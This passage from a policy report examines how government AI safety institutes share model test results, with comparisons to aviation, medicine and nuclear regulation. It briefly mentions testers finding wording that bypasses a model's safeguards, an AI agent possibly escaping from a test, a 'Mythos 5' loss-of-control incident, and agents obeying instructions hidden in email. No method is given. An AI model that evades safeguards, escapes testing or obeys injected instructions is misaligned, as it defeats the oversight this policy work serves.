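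The work may have had effects that left no public evidence. An institute may have given a developer its findings in private, and better methods could improve many later tests without anyone mentioning the Network. The institutes that helped find the scoring error in the pilot also test models for their own governments, and they presumably check for the same error there. But such effects are very hard to trace to a particular decision.

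Europe is the most likely place for a decision that can be traced to the common guidance. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The EU's AI Office is also a member of the Network and has helped to run its tests. If the office rejected a developer's safety evaluation and cited the guidance as a reason, that would be good evidence that the guidance had changed a decision. The guidance would be more useful for such decisions if it covered agents and explained how to interpret a result.

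## How confidentiality and national interest set the limits

AI institutes exchange testing methods fairly easily, but they have shared much less about the unreleased models that worry their governments most. Secrecy does not have to prevent an exchange. American and European medicines inspectors now read each other's reports on factories, even though those factories hold many trade secrets. The table compares the conditions agencies worked under in eight cases.

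| Case | Who owns the information | Can a safety body compel it? | May it pass on trade secrets? | Must the receiver act? | Do members pay? | How far do the parties compete? | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash research | Mostly the governments that did it | Seldom needs to | Seldom arises | No | Each for its own work | Strongly, in car sales | Common tests, some used in UN rules |
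| Aircraft approvals | Manufacturer | Yes, by refusing approval | Seldom needs to, as the maker applies to both regulators | Must accept "basic" changes | No | Strongly, through Boeing and Airbus | Reliance; extra conditions for the 737 MAX |
| Medicine factory inspections | Drug company | Yes | Yes, under a 2012 American law | Normally accepts the inspection | No | Moderately | Reliance |
| Joint nuclear experiments | The members that run them | No need, as members agree on access beforehand | Only among members at first | No | Yes | Little | Shared data and codes |
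| Nuclear warnings before 2011 | Operator or regulator | Only at home | Only if the sender agrees | No | No | Little | Exchange |
| US–Soviet reactor safety | Soviet state; American companies | Only at home | Seldom arose for Soviet data | No | Not at first | Military rivals | Probably helped to shape an American rule |
| British–American AI tests | Developer | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | No | Allies, but the developers are American | Joint reports; developers fixed some faults |
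| AI Network exercises | Developers own models, institutes own tests | Mostly no | Only if the developer agrees | No | Each for its own work | Moderately | Common methods and guidance |

Regulators relied on each other most where they controlled access to a market. Boeing cannot sell an airliner in Europe, and a European company cannot sell a medicine in America, without the local regulator's approval, so the regulator can insist on seeing the evidence. A company that dislikes how the regulator shares that evidence cannot respond by withholding data on its next product. AI institutes do not control market access, so they cannot compel developers to share evidence in this way.

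Nuclear regulators could make their own operators report faults, and they had little commercial reason to hide those faults from each other. But a regulator that received a warning could still ignore it, as Japan's did with the American B.5.b measures.

Competition limits the sharing of safety research less than one might expect. The FAA and EASA rely on each other's work even though Boeing and Airbus are rivals, and American regulators learned about repairing brittle reactor vessels from a military enemy. In joint nuclear experiments, members had a right to the results because they had paid for them.

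Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Aviation and medicines regulators have had decades to gain their powers and get to know each other, so their age may explain part of their success. The British and American AI institutes achieved more than expected given their weak legal position, probably because a developer has good reason to cooperate when testers find a fault that it can quietly fix.

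### Commercial secrecy and originator control

Governments use originator control mainly for secret documents. It lets the supplier of information decide who else may see it. Under the UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), only the foreign government or international organisation that owns a document can decide whether its security marking is still valid. A British official who thinks the marking is wrong has to consult the owner.

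AI developers get similar control through their contracts with institutes. If an institute finds a flaw that a foreign partner should know about, it may need the developer's permission to tell the partner. The partner may need permission again to tell its own country's cybersecurity agency.

When testing concerns national security, the government as well as the developer may control who sees the findings. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the American government may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If the government classified a finding, CAISI would need both official clearance and the developer's consent before sharing it with AISI.

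An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has reason to share less than its contracts allow. Lara Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that companies may withhold information from an institute that spreads it too widely, which is especially damaging if the institute cannot compel disclosure or does not know what to ask for. When AISI passes on a finding, the partner gets most of the benefit, while AISI risks losing access to the next model. Developers can also get their models tested elsewhere, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

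Developers' fears are most reasonable when a disclosure is public, because publication can help competitors copy a system. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which has to keep what it learns secret. Sharing between institutes carries some extra risk, but much less than publication.

Originator control can work without a new request every time information is shared. American agencies once had to get the originating agency's approval before passing on classified information. According to FindLaw, an agency may now pass on newer documents unless the originator has marked them as needing approval. Institutes could ask developers for a similar default, which would let named partners see any test result the developer hasn't marked as too sensitive. This would save time, although a cautious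 developer could mark everything.

### Why a test can be dangerous to circulate

A test for a dangerous ability usually contains some dangerous information. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers write difficult questions about doing so and record the correct answers. To find out how well it can hack, they develop instructions and tools that bring out its full ability. Anyone who stole this material could use it with another model. Thurnherr adds that a hostile group could learn from leaked results which lines of research are worth pursuing.

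The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that hold a test. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 4% if two institutes hold the test, and about 18% if all ten members of the Network do. The 2% is invented, and real institutes differ, but adding members with weak security would raise the total risk further.

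Sharing a test can also ruin it, because the answers may end up in a model's training data. Institutes therefore want to hide their questions from developers, who also want to keep their models' inner workings secret from institutes.

The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do not adequately protect evaluators' secrets. The developer may be able to read the questions if it runs the model on its own computers, but if the institute runs the model, it has to protect a copy of an extremely valuable product.

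Better software might ease this problem. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing between organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such software is meant to let two parties run a calculation together without showing each other all of their inputs. The researchers who compared injury risks in American and European cars used a simpler method, adding up scores from databases that they could not combine. These methods protect the model and the questions, but they do not help when the answer itself is secret, as it may be if a model turns out to be very good at breaking into power stations.

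### The value of seeing a model first

A government that tests a model before anybody else gains a temporary advantage. It can fix weaknesses in its own networks before attackers have the model, learn how advanced the company's work is, and perhaps use the model itself. A medicines regulator such as the FDA gains no strategic advantage from reading about a factory before its European counterparts do.

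The American government appears to want all of these benefits. NIST's announcement lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements, and notes that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, was already using Anthropic's Mythos while the company withheld it from the public.

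The government has also wanted a say in who gets access to a model next. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The hold on British access that September was based on the same reasoning.

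Most of this advantage disappears when the developer releases the model, so national interest is a better argument for a short delay than for permanent secrecy. Even a short delay carries risks for the United States. British testers may find a flaw that American testers missed, and American companies and armed forces use much of the same software as their allies. An attacker who gets into an allied network may also find American secrets there.

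### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, wrote her proposal for the British and American institutes, which had better access to developers than other members of the Network. She begins with information that would be useful to share because it would help other institutes do their work, build trust or bring members closer to agreement. She then asks two questions:

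1. Could it include sensitive or proprietary information?
2. Could it advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security if it leaked?

If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, they should not share it with the Network for now, but might give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. This produces three tiers:

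- **"No Brainers", to share by default.** These are lessons about how to run an institute, including research plans and open questions; standards for evaluating models; standards for managing risk; testing software such as Inspect; and definitions of an AI incident.
- **The "Gray Area", to decide case by case.** It contains early results of safety and evaluation research; forecasts of what models will be able to do and the risks involved; detailed testing methods; results of tests done after release; and results of tests done before release, if the institute shares them only afterwards.
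- **"High Trust" information, to keep from the Network by default.** This covers reports of cyber incidents at developers; results of pre-release tests, if the institute would share them before release; access to unreleased models; and proprietary information such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), training data and secret algorithms.

The Network's record since then fits the proposal well. Its members have published guidance on evaluation and several use Inspect, both of which belong in the first tier. The British and American institutes tested unreleased models outside the Network, as the third tier would suggest, but they did so before Thurnherr published, so she was partly describing what institutes already did.

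A weakness of the scheme is that it considers usefulness only when deciding which information to put to the two questions. A yes to either question then keeps the information out of the Network, however useful it is. For example, a report of a cyber incident may reveal how to break into a developer's systems, but other institutes may urgently need it if an AI agent has escaped from a test. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports, which would be a sensible exception. The history of the stuck valve at Beznau suggests that an institute should also estimate what could happen if it withheld the information.

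Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that researchers should divide them further. She also warns that sharing can do harm even if nothing leaks, because institutes may stop checking each other's work or find it hard to change a strategy that several of them have adopted.

### One test result before and after release

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased American model on 50 private hacking challenges. The model solves 36, compared with 20 for the developer's previous model. The testers also find wording that gets around the new model's safeguards.

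Before release, both findings belong in the "High Trust" tier because they reveal the abilities and faults of a product that competitors have not seen. AISI tells the developer everything. It may tell CAISI if its contract allows, but the other eight members of the Network hear nothing.

After release, the results move to the "Gray Area". AISI should probably publish the score, which is now much less sensitive because competitors can test the model themselves. The form of words may have lost commercial value, but it is more dangerous than before because anyone can now try it on the model. AISI should keep it from the public at least until the developer has blocked it. Release therefore makes the score safer to share and the form of words riskier, although Thurnherr puts both in a single category of test results.

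Waiting also means the other eight members learn about the model's hacking ability only when attackers can use it. AISI could instead send them a short warning before release, telling them to expect a large improvement and to fix known faults quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that bodies for sharing AI security information put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. Even this warning might need the developer's consent, but that consent would be easier to get than permission to send the full results.

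AISI should also record who knew what and when. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a timeline of their tests and results, including who received the results at each stage, and explain any restrictions on publication. Outsiders could then check whether the warning arrived in time to be useful.

### The Canadian case for openness

In February 2026, the Network's members listed the question of what evaluators should share as one of several still open, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Later that year, the Canadian institute addressed the question in a paper published by ISED, Canada's industry department, arguing that evaluators should be as open as possible by default and decide deliberately what to withhold.

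The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should nearly always give a margin of error as well. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly could have a true success rate between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scores 87 is not clearly better. By a similar calculation, the likely range is about 58% to 83% for the invented model that solved 36 of 50 hacking challenges and about 28% to 54% for its predecessor, so the improvement is probably real.

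The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators withhold three kinds of material: data that could help somebody cause serious harm, such as questions about making weapons; details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards; and a large part of their test questions, so that developers cannot train models on them. Instead of releasing dangerous data, evaluators can describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with harmless examples.

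How much to disclose also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a fault to fix it. In the invented case, AISI would publish the hacking score and its margin of error, give the form of words to the developer and perhaps to other institutes, and keep most of the challenges private.

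The Canadian paper and Thurnherr's proposal differ on how much to share with the Network. Thurnherr sees it as a fairly large group whose members might leak, and would be cautious about giving them detailed testing methods. The Canadian institute names the same members as suitable recipients even for ways of defeating safeguards. Thurnherr's caution suits Britain and the United States, which have more secrets to lose, while the Canadian position suits a country with fewer leading developers and more to learn from its partners.

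The larger gap in the Canadian paper is that it does not list commercial secrecy among the reasons for withholding information. An evaluator that believes in openness may still have signed a contract that forbids it to publish. The paper's advice works for tests of public models but is little help in deciding what AISI may tell Canada about an unreleased one.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to handle both kinds of secrecy. It sets out four levels of disclosure, from full publication to a public record that something is being withheld and why. At one intermediate level, researchers share sensitive material only with vetted people who will try to reproduce the results. The paper draws a comparison with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. A public record would be valuable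 even without results, because other institutes would know what to ask for.

### Remedies from other fields

The most obvious remedy to borrow is legal permission to share trade secrets. The 2012 American law would be a poor model for AISI, because AISI cannot demand such secrets. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is more general. It lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but it is doubtful whether AISI would qualify, because it regulates nobody.

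The United States would probably need a new law to let CAISI share developers' secrets with foreign partners. Federal laboratories must not disclose trade secrets they receive under formal cooperative research agreements, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* summarises. CAISI's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic may fall outside that rule, because a spokesperson described them as "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Even so, CAISI could hardly send secrets abroad without clear authority. A standard clause in developers' contracts naming the partners who may see results would be quicker. Developers might accept it if the institutes agreed not to repeat each other's tests.

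AI institutes could also assess each other, as the FDA and the EU did before relying on each other's inspectors. They would need to examine computer security, staff vetting and control of dangerous tests. AISI would have to explain how it lost control of Mythos 5. In an older precedent from intelligence, Britain adopted American-style background checks in 1952 so that the United States would share information about nuclear weapons.

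If each of the Network's ten members assessed all the others, they would need 90 assessments. A joint team would need only ten, and every member could read the reports. Even ten would take skilled staff away from testing models, so the Network should probably start with the few institutes that want access to the most sensitive results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that institutes will also need secure systems for sharing their data.

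Joint funding could work for things that no institute can easily build alone, such as large simulated networks for hacking tests or a private bank of questions in many languages. Members would agree on ownership before anyone knew the results, as members of the nuclear experiments that replaced Halden do. Canada's institute already has a partnership with AISI, signed in July 2025, to fund research on alignment (ways to make AI systems do what people intend), according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. *AI Security Priorities* suggests membership fees or contribution rules to keep exchanges going. But members who pay for a test gain no right to the model, which still belongs to the developer.

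A duty to answer serious warnings would be the least demanding remedy. For AI, it would first require an agreed definition of an incident. It would also have to bind someone with the power to act, because AISI can advise developers to fix a model but cannot order them to. In Britain, a minister could promise to respond to warnings from partner institutes.

People also have to be willing to report incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to recommend separating reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate. Independent investigation would improve on the handling of the Mythos 5 incident, which AISI and Anthropic each investigated although both had been involved. Removing all liability would go too far, since a developer should not escape responsibility for negligence by reporting it.

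### Does AI differ too much?

AI changes faster than aircraft or medicines. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that checks before release must therefore keep changing, and that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. This is a strong objection to mutual recognition of test results, because a method that both sides trusted last year may miss an ability that appeared this year. It is a weaker objection to assessing institutes, whose security and staff change more slowly than the models. Rapid change also makes prompt answers to warnings more valuable.

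Because there are so few leading developers, CAISI could cover much of the American industry by agreeing a standard clause with five companies. But an anonymous warning about a frontier model would be easy to trace, and each company has considerable bargaining power. Aviation also has few large manufacturers, but Boeing needs European approval and Airbus needs American approval, so each regulator has something the other side wants. Britain has no developer that could give it the same influence over Washington.

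AI's closeness to military power is harder to overcome. Civil regulators can discuss an airliner without discussing fighter jets, or a power station without discussing submarine reactors. But an AI model that can help a bank find flaws in its own software can also help a spy agency find flaws in an enemy's. Better security at AISI would reassure an American official who feared a leak, but not one who wanted to keep an advantage over every other country, including Britain.

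That still allows partners to share findings of little use to an attacker, such as how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. They can also disclose that a model's safeguards have failed without revealing the method that defeated them. The most sensitive results may have to go through intelligence channels, as Britain and Canada have arranged. Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU institutions are outside the Five Eyes, so they would need separate arrangements to receive these results.
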